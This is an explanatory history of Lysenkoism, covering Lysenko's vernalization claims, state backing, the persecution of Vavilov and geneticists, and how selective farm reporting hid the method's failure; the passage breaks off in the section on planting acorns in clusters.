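# Lysenkoism and political control of scientific conclusions in state-run research

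## Soviet farming, state science and the dispute over heredity

Lysenkoism refers to the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko's doctrines on heredity and farming, and to the political campaign that imposed them on Soviet biology. From the 1930s to 1964, the Soviet leadership backed Lysenko's claim that a plant's surroundings can change its heredity. It put his supporters in charge of farm research, and in August 1948 it banned genetics, the rival theory, from laboratories and lecture halls.

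DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, estimate that a bibliography of the Lysenko affair would contain more than 1,000 items, and they describe the affair as a textbook example of political authorities overriding academic freedom. Governments often pressure scientists, mostly over money or what gets published, but in this case the ruling party decided a question of biological fact that breeding experiments could answer. Most biologists elsewhere thought the experiments had already answered it. The party chose the wrong answer, and scientists who continued to defend the right one lost their posts and in some cases their lives.

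Lysenko (1898–1976) came from a peasant family in Ukraine and studied agriculture by correspondence. His chief opponent was Nikolai Vavilov, a botanist who had collected crop seeds in some fifty countries and who led Soviet plant breeding until the mid-1930s. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Isaak Prezent, a philosopher of biology, supplied much of the ideology and helped Lysenko turn a set of claims about treating seed into a general theory of heredity. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, say Prezent joined Lysenko in 1932, while deJong-Lambert and Krementsov say 1934.

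The two men called their theory Michurinist biology, after Ivan Michurin, a celebrated breeder of fruit trees who died in 1935. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Michurin's main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's. Vavilov, who knew Michurin, said he had doubted Mendel's laws for a practical reason. Growers multiply fruit trees from cuttings and grafts, so fruit breeders, unlike wheat breeders, can ignore much of what happens in sexual reproduction.

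### Two theories and one wheat plant

Classical genetics holds that genes carry heredity. Genes sit on chromosomes, threads in the cell nucleus, and parents pass copies of them to their offspring in proportions that Gregor Mendel worked out in the nineteenth century. Soil, weather and care affect how a plant grows, but they do not change its genes to suit those conditions. Genes sometimes mutate, but not in response to what the plant needs. Geneticists therefore distinguish a plant's genotype (what it inherits and can pass on) from its phenotype (its observable traits).

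Lysenko denied that there was any special hereditary substance, in the chromosomes or anywhere else. *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950), the English edition of his 1948 report, defines heredity as "the property of a living body to require definite conditions for its life" and to respond to conditions in a definite way. He held that heredity belongs to the whole body, which builds itself out of what it takes in. In his view, a plant forced to take in unsuitable conditions undergoes a change in metabolism, the changed substances feed into its reproductive cells, and the next generation has different requirements. This is a version of the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an old idea that still had some defenders among biologists outside the Soviet Union.

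An experiment starting with a single wheat plant shows where the theories differ. Winter wheat, sown in autumn, needs weeks of cold before it will flower properly, while spring wheat flowers without it. A grower soaks the seed of one winter wheat plant, chills it before sowing, harvests the grain, and repeats the process for two or three generations. The grower then sows the last of the grain in spring without chilling it.

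According to classical genetics, the offspring of spring wheat exposed to cold will still be spring wheat, because cold does not change the genes that make it a spring variety. Lysenko predicted that they would be winter wheat. He claimed in his report that low temperatures, applied over two or three generations, turn spring cereals into winter ones, and that the offspring need cold, though their ancestors did not.

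It matters that the experiment starts from one plant, because a sack of spring wheat seed may hold a few winter types. If a farmer sows it in autumn, a hard frost will kill mostly the spring types, and the crop will seem to have changed its nature when only the mixture has changed. Lysenko also allowed from the start that acquired changes "may not always, or not fully" reach the offspring, so by his terms a geneticist who repeated the experiment and got spring wheat had not refuted the theory.

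Now cross the spring plant with a winter one. The gene that matters most goes by the name *VRN1*, and one dominant spring variant of it is enough to make a spring wheat, as Milec, Strejčková and Šafář (2023), in *Contemplation on wheat vernalization*, explain. Suppose the parents differ at a single copy of this gene. The hybrids are then all spring wheat. When they pollinate themselves, each of their offspring has a one-in-two chance of getting the winter variant through the pollen and a one-in-two chance of getting it through the egg, so a quarter get it from both sides and need cold. That is Mendel's ratio of 3:1. (Bread wheat carries the gene on three different pairs of chromosomes. Where the parents differ at two of them, the winter share drops to one in sixteen.)

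Lysenko responded to the 3:1 ratio at a conference in Moscow in October 1939, where Vavilov also spoke. Their speeches appeared in English in *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (1940), by Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov. Lysenko granted that the ratio occurs as an average but called it a statistical regularity, not a biological one. He complained that a theory which fixed the ratio in advance left people unable to direct how hybrids turn out. This is a weak argument, since a law of nature may well be inconvenient. He also admitted that he had first denied the ratio in print "without any experiment", although he said that his colleagues' later trials had borne him out.

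Lysenko had a better case on the usefulness of genetics. Vavilov pointed to American hybrid maize, sown on more than 15 million acres in 1938, and to a new Canadian wheat that resisted stem rust. Lysenko answered that Soviet stations had inbred their own cross-pollinating crops for ten to twenty years, on the geneticists' instructions, and he asked to see one variety that this work had produced. He then read out Vavilov's earlier complaints that breeders, in the West as well as in the Soviet Union, paid little attention to genetics. The quotations damaged Vavilov's case because they showed that genetics had so far given Soviet farms less than its advocates liked to suggest. They had no bearing on whether genes exist, but a minister waiting for grain could easily confuse the two questions.

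### What chilling does to a seed

Lysenko's fame began with vernalization, the chilling of moistened seed before sowing so that the plant flowers earlier. The effect is real, and plant physiologists still study it. *The role of seasonal flowering responses in adaptation of grasses*, a review of the field, gives an effective range of roughly 0 to 10°C and notes that the treatment works on both soaked seed and growing plants, even in total darkness. Longer chilling brings earlier flowering, up to a saturation point. Milec and colleagues give an effective period of three to eight weeks for winter wheat. In the wild, the need for chilling keeps wheat from flowering in a mild autumn and losing its flowers to frost.

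A farmer whose winter wheat keeps dying in the ground can soak and chill the seed indoors, sow it in spring and still get ears. Lysenko did not discover this effect. Borinskaya and colleagues trace its study to John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia in the nineteenth century, and to Gustav Gassner in Germany early in the twentieth.

Vernalization can make a crop ripen earlier, but this does not necessarily raise yields. Earlier ripening can save a crop where the season is short. However, a plant that flowers sooner grows fewer leaves beforehand, and soaking and chilling seed by the tonne takes labour and may spoil some of it. Only field trials that include untreated plots can show whether the treatment benefits a farm overall, and according to Borinskaya and colleagues, the earlier researchers had seen no gain in yield.

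The claim that the effect passes to the offspring is false, although the cold does leave a mark on the plant itself. During chilling, chemical tags change on the proteins around which the DNA of the *VRN1* gene is wound, and the gene becomes more active. Milec and colleagues say that the full mechanism remains unknown. The chilled state then passes from cell to cell as the plant grows, which is why a seed treated in March can flower early in June. *Vernalization treatment induces site-specific DNA hypermethylation at the VERNALIZATION-A1 (VRN-A1) locus*, a study of winter wheat, describes the signal as surviving ordinary cell division but resetting in the next sexual generation, so the grain of a chilled plant needs chilling again.

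Geneticists in the 1930s had none of this molecular detail. They relied on breeding records, which showed varieties keeping their character over many generations, and on decades of work with chromosomes under the microscope. They also had a working method for producing the spring wheat Lysenko wanted, which was to cross a spring variant of the gene into a winter variety and select among the descendants. This took several years, and Soviet officials around 1930 did not think they could wait that long.

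### Strong science, failing farms

A decade earlier, Soviet genetics was among the best in the world and seemed secure. American geneticists such as Hermann Muller and Calvin Bridges came to work there, and Soviet researchers went to laboratories in the United States and Germany. Vavilov built an unequalled seed collection and a network of breeding stations to use it. The new government willingly funded this work. The English geneticist William Bateson, after a visit in the mid-1920s, judged its wish to promote science "perfectly sincere" and added that Russia's rulers seemed to regard science as the best propaganda. More than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad in January 1929, and the country's leaders sent telegrams. A year later, Vavilov wrote to a colleague abroad that research conditions were continuously improving.

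He was writing as Joseph Stalin's government forced peasants to give up their separate holdings and join collective farms, a campaign that began in the late 1920s. The state also seized grain. Harvests failed, and drought made things worse in the south. Borinskaya and colleagues put the death toll of the 1932–1933 famine at about 6 million. Vernalization spread across Soviet farms in these years on official orders.

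The crisis led the government to spend heavily on agricultural research and greatly expand it, which pleased the scientists. But the government also wanted results at once, and it had come to distrust the people best placed to produce them. The Shakhty trial, a show trial of engineers in 1928, had opened a campaign against "bourgeois specialists", meaning experts trained before the revolution, and officials were looking for replacements from worker and peasant families. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov connect Lysenko's rapid promotion to this shortage of acceptable staff. He was a peasant's son offering a cheap, quick remedy, which suited the government regardless of how the remedy performed in trials.

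### One employer, one publisher

Farm research came under the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (the Lenin Academy, or VASKhNIL by its Russian initials), which the government founded in 1929 with Vavilov as its first president. The Academy ran institutes and experimental stations across the country, and *Anti-science kills* describes it as the scientific branch of the Commissariat of Agriculture, the farm ministry. In January 1939 the state ordered the Academy and the ministry to produce a cold-resistant winter rye for Siberia within two to three years and a winter wheat within three to five.

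The USSR Academy of Sciences was a separate and far older body that covered every field of learning. At its 200th anniversary in the 1920s, half of its 47 full members had been members since before the revolution. It had its own Institute of Genetics, which Vavilov also directed.

Geneticists could formally turn to two academies, but both answered to the Communist Party, whose Central Committee supervised science through its departments and could overrule ministry and academy alike. Scientists understood this. The 1939 conference came about because a group of geneticists had written to Andrei Zhdanov, a secretary of the Central Committee, and party philosophers judged the speeches. Geneticists appealed to the party for protection just as Lysenko appealed to it for support. This was sensible, since no other body had the power to settle the dispute, but it meant that both sides had accepted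 the party's authority to do so. Having two academies also did little to limit Lysenko's influence, since by the end of 1940 he was president of one and head of the Institute of Genetics in the other.

The party's opinion was hard to escape because the state employed practically every scientist and owned the presses. Vavilov saw mainly the advantages of this, or said he did. In his 1939 speech he contrasted Soviet expansion with the United States, where Harvard's Bussey Institute was closing and the journal *Genetics* had to ask its readers for donations. Yet American breeders could work for universities, government stations or private seed firms, and a director who disliked one theory of heredity could not drive it out of all of them. In the same speech Vavilov reported that the Commissariat of Agriculture was changing the methods of all the Soviet breeding stations to suit Lysenko, without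 experimental data to justify the change. Although he was the most eminent plant scientist in the country, Vavilov needed official permission to print a general article defending genetics. He also asked for a journal, since Lysenko's *Vernalization* circulated widely while geneticists could publish only shortened, specialised papers in the bulletins of the Academy of Sciences.

### Main dates

The dates follow Borinskaya and colleagues.

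- **1929:** The government founds the Lenin Academy and appoints Vavilov its president.
- **1931:** The authorities order farms to adopt vernalization immediately.
- **1932–1933:** Famine kills about 6 million people.
- **1935:** Vavilov loses the presidency of the Lenin Academy. Lysenko begins to present his ideas as a continuation of Michurin's.
- **1938:** Lysenko becomes president of the Lenin Academy.
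- **1940:** The secret police arrest Vavilov, who dies in prison in 1943.
- **August 1948:** A session of the Lenin Academy makes Michurinist biology official doctrine, and the authorities ban genetics.
- **October 1964:** The Central Committee removes Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor and Lysenko's last patron, and Lysenko loses the support of the state.

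## How Lysenko's seed treatment won state backing, 1928–1935

In 1925, fresh from his correspondence course, Lysenko went to Azerbaijan as a junior researcher at a breeding station that belonged to Vavilov's plant institute. He worked on beans that farmers could sow in winter and feed to their livestock in early spring, when there was little other green fodder. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, this work led him to ask how temperature controls a plant's development. He went on to study the effect of cold on cotton, wheat, rye, oats and barley. Borinskaya and colleagues report that his superior, Nikolai Derevitskii, an expert in farm statistics, encouraged him to use a method designed by Gavriil Zaitsev, a colleague of Vavilov's.

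From this work, Lysenko formed a hypothesis he called phasic development. He proposed that a plant passes through stages in a fixed order, each requiring its own conditions, and cannot begin one stage until it has completed the previous one. He considered growth in size a separate process. Winter wheat that never gets cold, for example, can put out leaves for months without coming any closer to flowering.

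Winter cereals kept dying of frost. Lysenko claimed that yields would rise greatly if farmers chilled the seed and sowed it in spring instead. When the state adopted the method, nobody had shown that it had this effect.

### The Ukrainian commissariat

Lysenko's first powerful backer was Aleksandr Shlikhter, Ukraine's People's Commissar (minister) for Agriculture, who began to publicise vernalization as a miracle technique. In the autumn of 1929 Lysenko got his own laboratory, created for work on vernalization, at a new institute of genetics and breeding in Odessa.

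Historians have usually credited newspapers with much of Lysenko's fame. Lukas Joos disagrees in a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's edited volume. He finds that the press was repeating the views of officials at the Ukrainian commissariat, who had their own reasons to favour Lysenko. In the words of his title, the commissariat "discovered for Lysenko that he had made a scientific discovery".

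If Joos is right, officials had tied their own reputations to the seed treatment by announcing it as a miracle, so they could not drop Lysenko as easily as a newspaper editor could. They also ran the farm administration that would have to report whether the treatment worked.

On 11 November 1929 the national farming newspaper, *Sel'skokhoziaistvennaya gazeta*, printed the opinions of the breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin and the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov. All four agreed that vernalization was promising, and they advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. This was good advice, but following it would have taken a few seasons. Impatient officials at the commissariat could cite four leading experts who called the method promising and ignore their advice to test it first.

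Olga Elina's chapter in the same volume compares Lysenko's vernalization with an earlier scheme to show how far the scientific community helped his career. Before the revolution, Nikolai Demchinsky and his son Boris had promoted growing cereals in beds, a method that resembled vernalization and that they too offered as a cure for Russia's food shortages. Elina asks why Russia rejected their method but adopted Lysenko's.

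The comparison helps correct the picture of ignorant politicians imposing a crank on unwilling scientists, but it cannot show how much the scientists contributed, because the state had changed too. A tsarist minister who believed in the Demchinskys could have recommended their method to millions of separate peasant households, but most of them would probably have ignored him. Stalin's government was acquiring the means to give orders through collective farms. According to *Статистические данные по сельскому хозяйству Союза ССР*, the statistical tables in the official farming yearbook for 1935, these farms took in 1.7 per cent of peasant households in 1928, 23.6 per cent in 1930 and 52.7 per cent in 1931.

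### The order of 1931 and the area sown

In 1931, when collective farms first held a majority of households, the authorities ordered the immediate introduction of vernalization, about two years after the specialists' warning. The agriculture ministry also created a bulletin to popularise the method before Lysenko had the test results that a journal would normally print. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine dates the bulletin to 1931, while deJong-Lambert and Krementsov date it to 1932.

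The area sown with treated seed grew quickly, though how quickly is hard to establish. The best-documented figure is about a million hectares in 1934, which Vavilov gave in *Советское научное растениеводство* ("Soviet scientific plant growing"), an article for the 1935 yearbook. He supported the method and had no reason to understate its spread. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine mentions reports of "many millions of hectares" in the early 1930s, which is difficult to reconcile with Vavilov's figure unless it adds several years together or repeats the inflated claims of Lysenko's supporters.

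A million hectares was a very large area for an untested treatment. At roughly 100 kilograms of seed per hectare, farm workers would have had to soak, chill, turn and sow some 100,000 tonnes of damp grain. Yet the treated fields made up less than 1 per cent of the total Soviet sown area, which was 131.5 million hectares in 1934 according to official tables.

### Two to three years against four to five

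Officials had strong reasons to want a quick method. By the same official tables, grain harvests fell from 73.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 69.5 million in 1931, while the amount the state took rose from 10.8 million tonnes to 22.8 million. The state's share of the crop therefore rose from about a seventh to about a third. The number of horses, which still did much of the ploughing, dropped from 33.5 million in 1928 to 19.6 million in 1932. In September 1932 the party leadership and the government ordered a shift from expanding the sown area to raising the yield of each hectare. Better machinery and fertiliser would have helped, but factories had to make them first. Vernalization needed only a shed, water, a thermometer and the labour of people already on the farm.

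Lysenko also competed with geneticists over new varieties. They promised to produce them in four to five years, and he said he could do it in two to three.

His figure should have worried anyone who understood ordinary breeding. A breeder crosses two wheats in the first summer and grows the hybrids in the second. Their offspring, grown in the third summer, are the first to show different combinations of traits, and they do not yet breed true. On average, each plant still carries two different versions of half the genes that differed between the parents. Self-pollination halves that share with every generation, to a quarter and then an eighth. The breeder also has to compare the best lines with existing varieties and multiply a few handfuls of seed into tonnes. With one crop a year, three years is roughly how long it takes to reach the point where selection can start. Greenhouses allow extra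 generations, and the geneticists must have been counting on some such shortcut, because four to five years was already fast.

A minister could not easily check any of this, and he had two bids to choose between. Suppose a job really takes five years, and several honest breeders give estimates ranging from three years to seven. If the minister funds the lowest estimate, he funds the most overoptimistic breeder. A bidder who does not much care whether his estimate is true can always go lower. A sponsor who chooses the most ambitious promise will therefore tend to choose the least careful bidder, even when he sincerely wants the result.

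A penalty for missing the deadline normally discourages such promises, but it protects the sponsor only if someone independent decides whether the deadline was met. Lysenko soon reported that he had succeeded, even though the Soviet state punished failure savagely in these years. Borinskaya and colleagues call his reported achievements imaginary and describe him covering each disappointment with a fresh promise of higher yields.

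Breeders were also delivering new varieties during this period. Vavilov's yearbook article listed dozens, including *sarrubra*, a wheat bred from crosses between hard and soft wheats, which covered more than 200,000 hectares in 1935. But farms have to multiply a new variety's seed before it can spread, whereas they can treat seed they already have as soon as they are ordered to. Under the 1931 order, vernalization had reached several times the area of *sarrubra* by 1934, though the difference in area doesn't show which did more for the harvest.

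Lysenko's manner also helped him. *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, on the site Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, notes that his backers preferred his "proletarian" plain speaking to the restraint of academic scientists. That restraint was partly a matter of class and training, but when Maksimov and his colleagues said "promising" and asked for tests, they were also telling officials how little anyone knew.

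### Vavilov's part

Vavilov publicly helped Lysenko for several years. In 1932 he reported enthusiastically on Lysenko's work to the Sixth International Genetics Congress in Ithaca, New York. After the famine of 1932–1933, Iakov Iakovlev, the Soviet agriculture commissar, asked Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance. Borinskaya and colleagues say that Vavilov helped in good faith. His praise for Lysenko in Ithaca, which came before Iakovlev's request, supports their view.

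Vavilov's enthusiasm had a sound scientific basis. A breeder can cross two plants only if they flower at the same time, and many southern varieties in Vavilov's collection did not flower properly in northern Russia. He wrote in his 1935 article that winter barleys from the Mediterranean died of cold near Leningrad when sown in autumn and failed to form ears when sown in spring. Between 1932 and 1934, his institute and Lysenko's in Odessa tried chilling the seed of wheats, barleys, oats and flax from around the world. The treated barleys from Algeria, Tunisia, Morocco and Egypt all ripened at Leningrad, and Algerian ones ripened even beyond the Arctic Circle. Vavilov could now breed from plants in his collection that he had been unable to cross before.

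Chilling helps a breeder cross plants whether or not its effect passes to the offspring, because the plant needs to flower only once, for the cross. Vavilov could therefore value the technique highly without accepting any of Lysenko's beliefs about heredity.

According to the historian Nils Roll-Hansen (2013), Vavilov praised Lysenko's plant physiology but was critical of his theories of heredity and breeding from the start, although he hesitated to say so in public. Vavilov hoped that proper experiments would in time convince even the political leaders. Roll-Hansen also thinks that Lysenko could not have begun his career without his small but genuine contributions to physiology, which scientists abroad respected. By Roll-Hansen's account, Lysenko began to push his ideas on genetics only in the mid-1930s, so geneticists had less to object to in 1932 than in 1936.

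This is fair to Vavilov on heredity, but in the 1935 article he praised more than Lysenko's physiology. He wrote that Lysenko's discovery was opening a new era in the control of plants, and he called vernalization "one of the greatest discoveries of recent times" in world plant growing. He admitted that its nature was "very little" understood and that much still had to be worked out for particular crops and varieties, but he said its huge practical importance was beyond doubt. He also said that tests on collective and state farms from 1932 to 1934 had shown higher wheat yields, the point on which specialists had asked for proof in 1929.

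He was well placed to know what proof required. Earlier in the same article he described the state network for testing crop varieties, which had 192 sites across the country and was testing about 2,000 varieties by a single strict method. He did not claim that vernalization had undergone comparable testing. The claim of higher yields rested on reports from farms, and he repeated it under his own name.

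It is hard to say how freely he wrote this. The yearbook was an official publication, the article opens with praise for the party, and 1935 was the year he lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy. Publicly attacking a method that the ministry had ordered farms to use on a million hectares would have been dangerous. Still, he could have praised the barley crosses and left out wheat yields on the farms, and a reader in the ministry would have assumed that the country's leading plant scientist vouched for both.

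### Practice as the test of truth

Marx had written that people must prove the truth of their thinking in practice, and Soviet officials adopted this as a working rule. Roll-Hansen calls it the "practice criterion of truth". The basic test of a theory was its short-term economic and social success, as judged by political authorities. In a report on his earlier research, which covered 1927 to 1937, he called it a "pragmatic view of science".

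The four specialists of 1929 wanted to find out whether the method raised yields, which was a sensible way to judge it. The problem arises when the same harvest is also used as evidence for what heredity is.

An early, good harvest from chilled seed would not show that Lysenko's account of the plant was right, because classical genetics predicts the same early crop. The two theories make different predictions only about the next generation, sown without chilling, and a ministry judging the treatment by this year's harvest has no reason to test them.

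Nobody could tell from the national harvest whether the treatment worked. If wheat yielded 750 kilograms a hectare and vernalization added a tenth, treating a million hectares would produce 75,000 tonnes of extra grain. By the official tables, the national harvest fell by about 14 million tonnes between 1930 and 1931 alone, so a gain or loss of 75,000 tonnes would have been too small to detect in the totals. Detecting it would have required the tests that the authorities had declined to wait for.

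The criterion also favoured whoever promised the earliest results. A theory that would give farms better wheat in five years had no success to show after one. Roll-Hansen's phrase "in the short run" matters because genetics needed years to produce results, while a favourable report on vernalization could be ready by autumn.

Judging theories by crop yields also changed who was competent to judge them. An official who could not follow an argument about chromosomes could read a column of yields without a geneticist to interpret it. *Why dogma into science won't go*, a Times Higher Education review of Roll-Hansen's book on the affair, says that Lysenko gained greatly by seeming to unite theory and practice. His opponents had trouble objecting because they talked in much the same way. Vavilov wrote in the 1935 article that practice had begun to outrun theory and was making increasing demands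 on it. He meant that Soviet farming needed better science, but the same statement could be used to argue for less of his kind of science.

Borinskaya and colleagues report that by 1935 vernalization had proved unrealistically laborious in practice and sometimes harmful, because the treated seed germinated less well. That same year, Lysenko became a member of the Lenin Academy and of the Central Executive Committee, nominally the highest body of the Soviet state.

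## How failed methods escaped refutation

The order of 1931 should have exposed vernalization quickly, because so many farms had to try it at once and it was expensive. Huxley's *Revelations in science*, a popular article, lists two drawbacks besides the labour: a doubled seed rate to make up for damaged kernels and a greater risk of covered smut, a fungus that fills the ears with spores. If a farm usually sowed 100 kilograms of seed per hectare, doubling the rate used another 100 kilograms, and the harvest had to rise by that much just to make up for the extra seed.

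The gains Lysenko claimed were hardly bigger. According to Huxley's figures, he claimed about 80 kilograms per hectare. Memorial University's *TD Lysenko (1898–1976)* mentions claims of up to 15 per cent more wheat, or about 110 kilograms per hectare on a field that normally yields 750. Either gain would have been a poor return for a farm that had to double its seed, and Lysenko still had to show that the gain existed.

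### Questionnaires in place of trials

Lysenko's evidence came from questionnaires that his institute sent to collective farms, which reported the yields of their treated and untreated fields. In a controlled trial, researchers would have sown both kinds of seed on neighbouring plots of one field, assigned the plots at random, and weighed the two harvests separately. The institute left all this to the farms. A chairman whose workers had chilled several tonnes of damp seed might well sow it on his best land, and the better soil could then raise the yield even if the treatment did nothing.

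The people filling in the forms were badly placed to report results more accurately. The historian Stephan Merl writes in *Why did the attempt under Stalin to increase agricultural productivity...* that most chairmen lacked even elementary knowledge of farming and that their main job was to carry out party orders. He adds that local officials cared only about success they could show quickly. The ministry had ordered vernalization, so a chairman who reported a loss implied either that the order was foolish or that he had carried it out badly.

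Harvest figures also became unreliable. Until 1933 they covered only the grain that reached the barn. In that year, as Merl explains, the state began to count everything that had ripened in the field, although farms lost between 20 and 30 per cent of it before storage. A field with 1,000 kilograms of standing grain per hectare might put 750 in the barn. If a farm estimated its treated crop in the field but weighed its untreated crop in the barn, it would record a gain of 250 kilograms per hectare even if the treatment had no effect.

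### A thousand farms and no effect

Unfalsified measurements can mislead just as badly if only some of them are reported. Suppose 1,000 farms each compare a treated plot with an untreated one, and the treatment has no effect. The plots' yields will still differ because soil, weeds and weather differ. Suppose these differences in yield follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 200 kilograms per hectare, so about two-thirds of the farms see a gap of less than 200 kilograms per hectare in either direction.

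About 500 farms will find that the treated plot did better and about 500 that it did worse. If all of them report, the gains and losses will nearly cancel, and the average difference will usually be within 6 or 7 kilograms of zero, since the standard error is 200 divided by the square root of 1,000.

If only the farms with a gain report their results, the reported gains average about 160 kilograms per hectare, because the upper half of a bell curve centered on zero averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. On land that yields 750 kilograms per hectare, the method appears to raise yields by more than a fifth, and all 500 reports show a gain. Collecting more reports does not correct the error. With 10,000 farms, 5,000 would report gains, and those gains would still average 160 kilograms.

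The average can still show a gain when some of the losing farms report. If one in three of them does, there are 500 gains averaging 160 kilograms and about 167 losses averaging the same amount, so the overall average is a gain of 80 kilograms, the figure Lysenko claimed. These numbers are invented, so the match doesn't prove anything about how he arrived at his figure, but it does show how little underreporting a claim of that size requires.

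Nobody in this example has lied, so a ministry that looked for forged returns would find none. Lysenko himself may have supported his claims with fraudulent data, as *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker* (2025), a commentary on American health policy, alleges.

### The station trials

In the mid-1930s, the breeder Petr Konstantinov, Petr Lisitsyn (one of the four specialists who had asked for testing in 1929) and Doncho Kostov, a Bulgarian geneticist working in the Soviet Union, published the obvious check, a comparison of treated and untreated wheat. Konstantinov had tested about 35 varieties at more than fifty stations over five years. The average gain from treatment was 4 kilograms per hectare, a twentieth of what Lysenko claimed. If a wheat grain weighs 40 milligrams, this is ten extra grains per square metre.

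Trials at fifty stations over five years give 250 comparisons. If these are independent and each varies as much as the farms in the example, the standard error is about 13 kilograms. A true gain of 80 kilograms would be about six times the standard error, so the trials would not have missed it, but a gain of 4 kilograms cannot be distinguished from zero.

The best defense of vernalization is that an average can hide local successes. Earlier ripening is useful where drought or rain regularly ruins the end of the season. This was roughly the view in the English-language literature of the time. In 1948 the plant scientist R. O. Whyte thought general adoption unlikely, except perhaps in parts of countries such as the Soviet Union and India where a few days' difference in ripening mattered. Someone who accepted this would have withdrawn the general order and asked which districts benefited.

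Lysenko replied by warning Konstantinov in print that when such false data were swept out of science, those who kept defending them would be swept out too, which did not explain why the stations had found almost nothing.

Lysenko could dismiss the stations because Soviet science policy already ranked farm practice above them. Roll-Hansen (2008), in *Wishful Science*, counts this practice criterion of truth among the policy's basic principles. Lysenko's admirers still present his version of it as a virtue. Lev Zhivotovsky (2014), in *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The unknown Lysenko"), writes that Lysenko valued only facts tested in the field on a large amount of material. But Konstantinov's material was also large and came from fields. The farm returns were more numerous, but collecting more of them could not correct the fault they had.

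### Statistics under suspicion

Choosing between 80 kilograms and 4 requires discussing sampling and chance, which Lysenko refused to do. Borinskaya and colleagues say that he denied statistics. He could not plead ignorance, since his first superior in Azerbaijan was an expert in the statistics of field trials. In 1939 he dismissed Mendel's 3:1 ratio as a statistical regularity and not a biological one, and the same attitude protected his seed treatment.

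Once Lysenko controlled Soviet biology, distrust of statistics spread to people who had no dispute with him over wheat. The entomologist Aleksandr Lyubishchev studied crop pests in Kyrgyzstan. His letters, collected in *Этика ученого* (1999) ("A scientist's ethics"), describe how colleagues in 1949 distrusted his research because it contained so much mathematical statistics. When he lectured in Leningrad on using statistics to classify insects, audience members nervously asked him whether the lecture contained heresy.

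Lyubishchev also described how mandatory standard procedures had replaced calculation. Following them supposedly made researchers' results scientific, while measuring the actual damage done by a pest, or whether a remedy paid for itself, was considered secondary. People who did such calculations were called "mathematicians, not biologists". His superiors wanted results that farms could adopt at once and that an ordinary collective farmer could understand.

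Advice that farmers cannot follow is useless to them, so that last demand had some merit. But a farmer can understand an instruction without knowing whether it works, and a researcher who may not calculate an average loss cannot tell him. The change also left no agreed way to show that a method had failed. Lysenko could always find one field with excellent results, and that field now counted for as much as 250 comparisons.

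### Careless hands and hidden enemies

Farmers still noticed that treated seed germinated badly. One explanation was that they had treated it wrongly, and this was often true. The biostatistician Zhivotovsky still uses this explanation to defend Lysenko, saying that experienced specialists got good results on small plots. On the farms, a slightly warm shed or slightly wet grain could overheat the seed or produce long sprouts that snapped in the sowing machine. Each variety, and sometimes the same variety in a different district, needed its own temperature and treatment time. Finding these required local experiments, and the country had too few trained people to run them.

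If the method needed skilled staff and preliminary experiments in every district, as this defence of Lysenko implies, then the specialists of 1929 were right and the order of 1931 was a mistake. Careless handling also doesn't explain Konstantinov's result, because trained staff ran his stations.

By 1935 Lysenko was freely using a second explanation for failure, that enemies had spoiled the work. In February of that year he told a congress of collective farmers in Moscow that class enemies had opposed vernalization in science as well as in the villages. Stalin called out from the hall, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!" Borinskaya and colleagues note that the explanation suited Stalin, who had already begun his policies of terror. It also spared the ministry, which had ordered the method, from sharing the blame.

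It was easy to accuse geneticists of sabotage. *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* (Soyfer, 2001) reports that Lysenko was calling genetics hostile to communism by 1934. If a geneticist then reported that vernalized wheat yielded no more than ordinary wheat, the finding counted as evidence of his hostility. At a meeting of the Lenin Academy's presidium in April 1937, Lysenko complained that its leaders gave his work poor support. The authorities shot the academy's president and two deputies soon afterwards.

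### Branching wheat

Lysenko also habitually made new promises before anyone had checked the previous ones. His many proposals, which Zhivotovsky lists with approval, included planting potatoes in summer, sowing wheat into stubble in Siberia, crossing plants within a single variety, trimming the tops of cotton plants, and using chickens to eat the weevils that attacked sugar beet. Some were sensible, but a fair test of any of them would have taken several seasons, and his few critics could not keep up.

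Lysenko's grandest promise was to turn wheat with branched ears into a farm crop within two or three years. Stalin gave him 200 grams of the seed late in 1946, during a famine that killed about 2 million people. That was enough to sow about 20 square metres at an ordinary rate. Lysenko said he would "retrain" the plants, although, as Borinskaya and colleagues point out, he knew that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat commercially had failed. He told Stalin to expect 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800, and 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions.

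A visitor can see at a glance that a branched ear holds far more grain than a normal one, but the yield of a field also depends on the number of ears. The promised figure works out at 1.5 kilograms of grain per square metre. If a branched ear carries 150 grains of 40 milligrams each, or 6 grams in all, every square metre would need 250 such ears. However, the wheat branches well only when the plants stand far apart in rich soil. That spacing leaves most of the field bare, and the branches largely disappear when the plants are crowded together.

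A few rows in a well-manured plot therefore proved nothing, but Lysenko could still display them. In October 1947 he wrote to Stalin about the branching wheat and used most of the letter to ask for help against the geneticists. In August 1948, during a session of the Lenin Academy, he took the delegates to see the wheat at Gorki Leninskie, his experimental farm outside Moscow. The city of Stavropol put up a sculpture of Lysenko and Stalin in 1952, with Stalin holding a branched ear, and demolished it in 1961. The deadline had passed by 1952, and the wheat never became a major crop.

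### Acorns planted in clusters

Before the wheat was due, Lysenko had turned to planting trees. In October 1948 the government and the Central Committee ordered shelterbelts planted across the steppe of European Russia and Ukraine. These long strips of woodland were meant to hold snow on the fields and keep the wind from blowing away the soil. Raising saplings for such an area would have taken years. Lysenko proposed sowing several acorns together in a cluster, leaving wide gaps between the rows for weeding machines, and otherwise leaving the seedlings untended.

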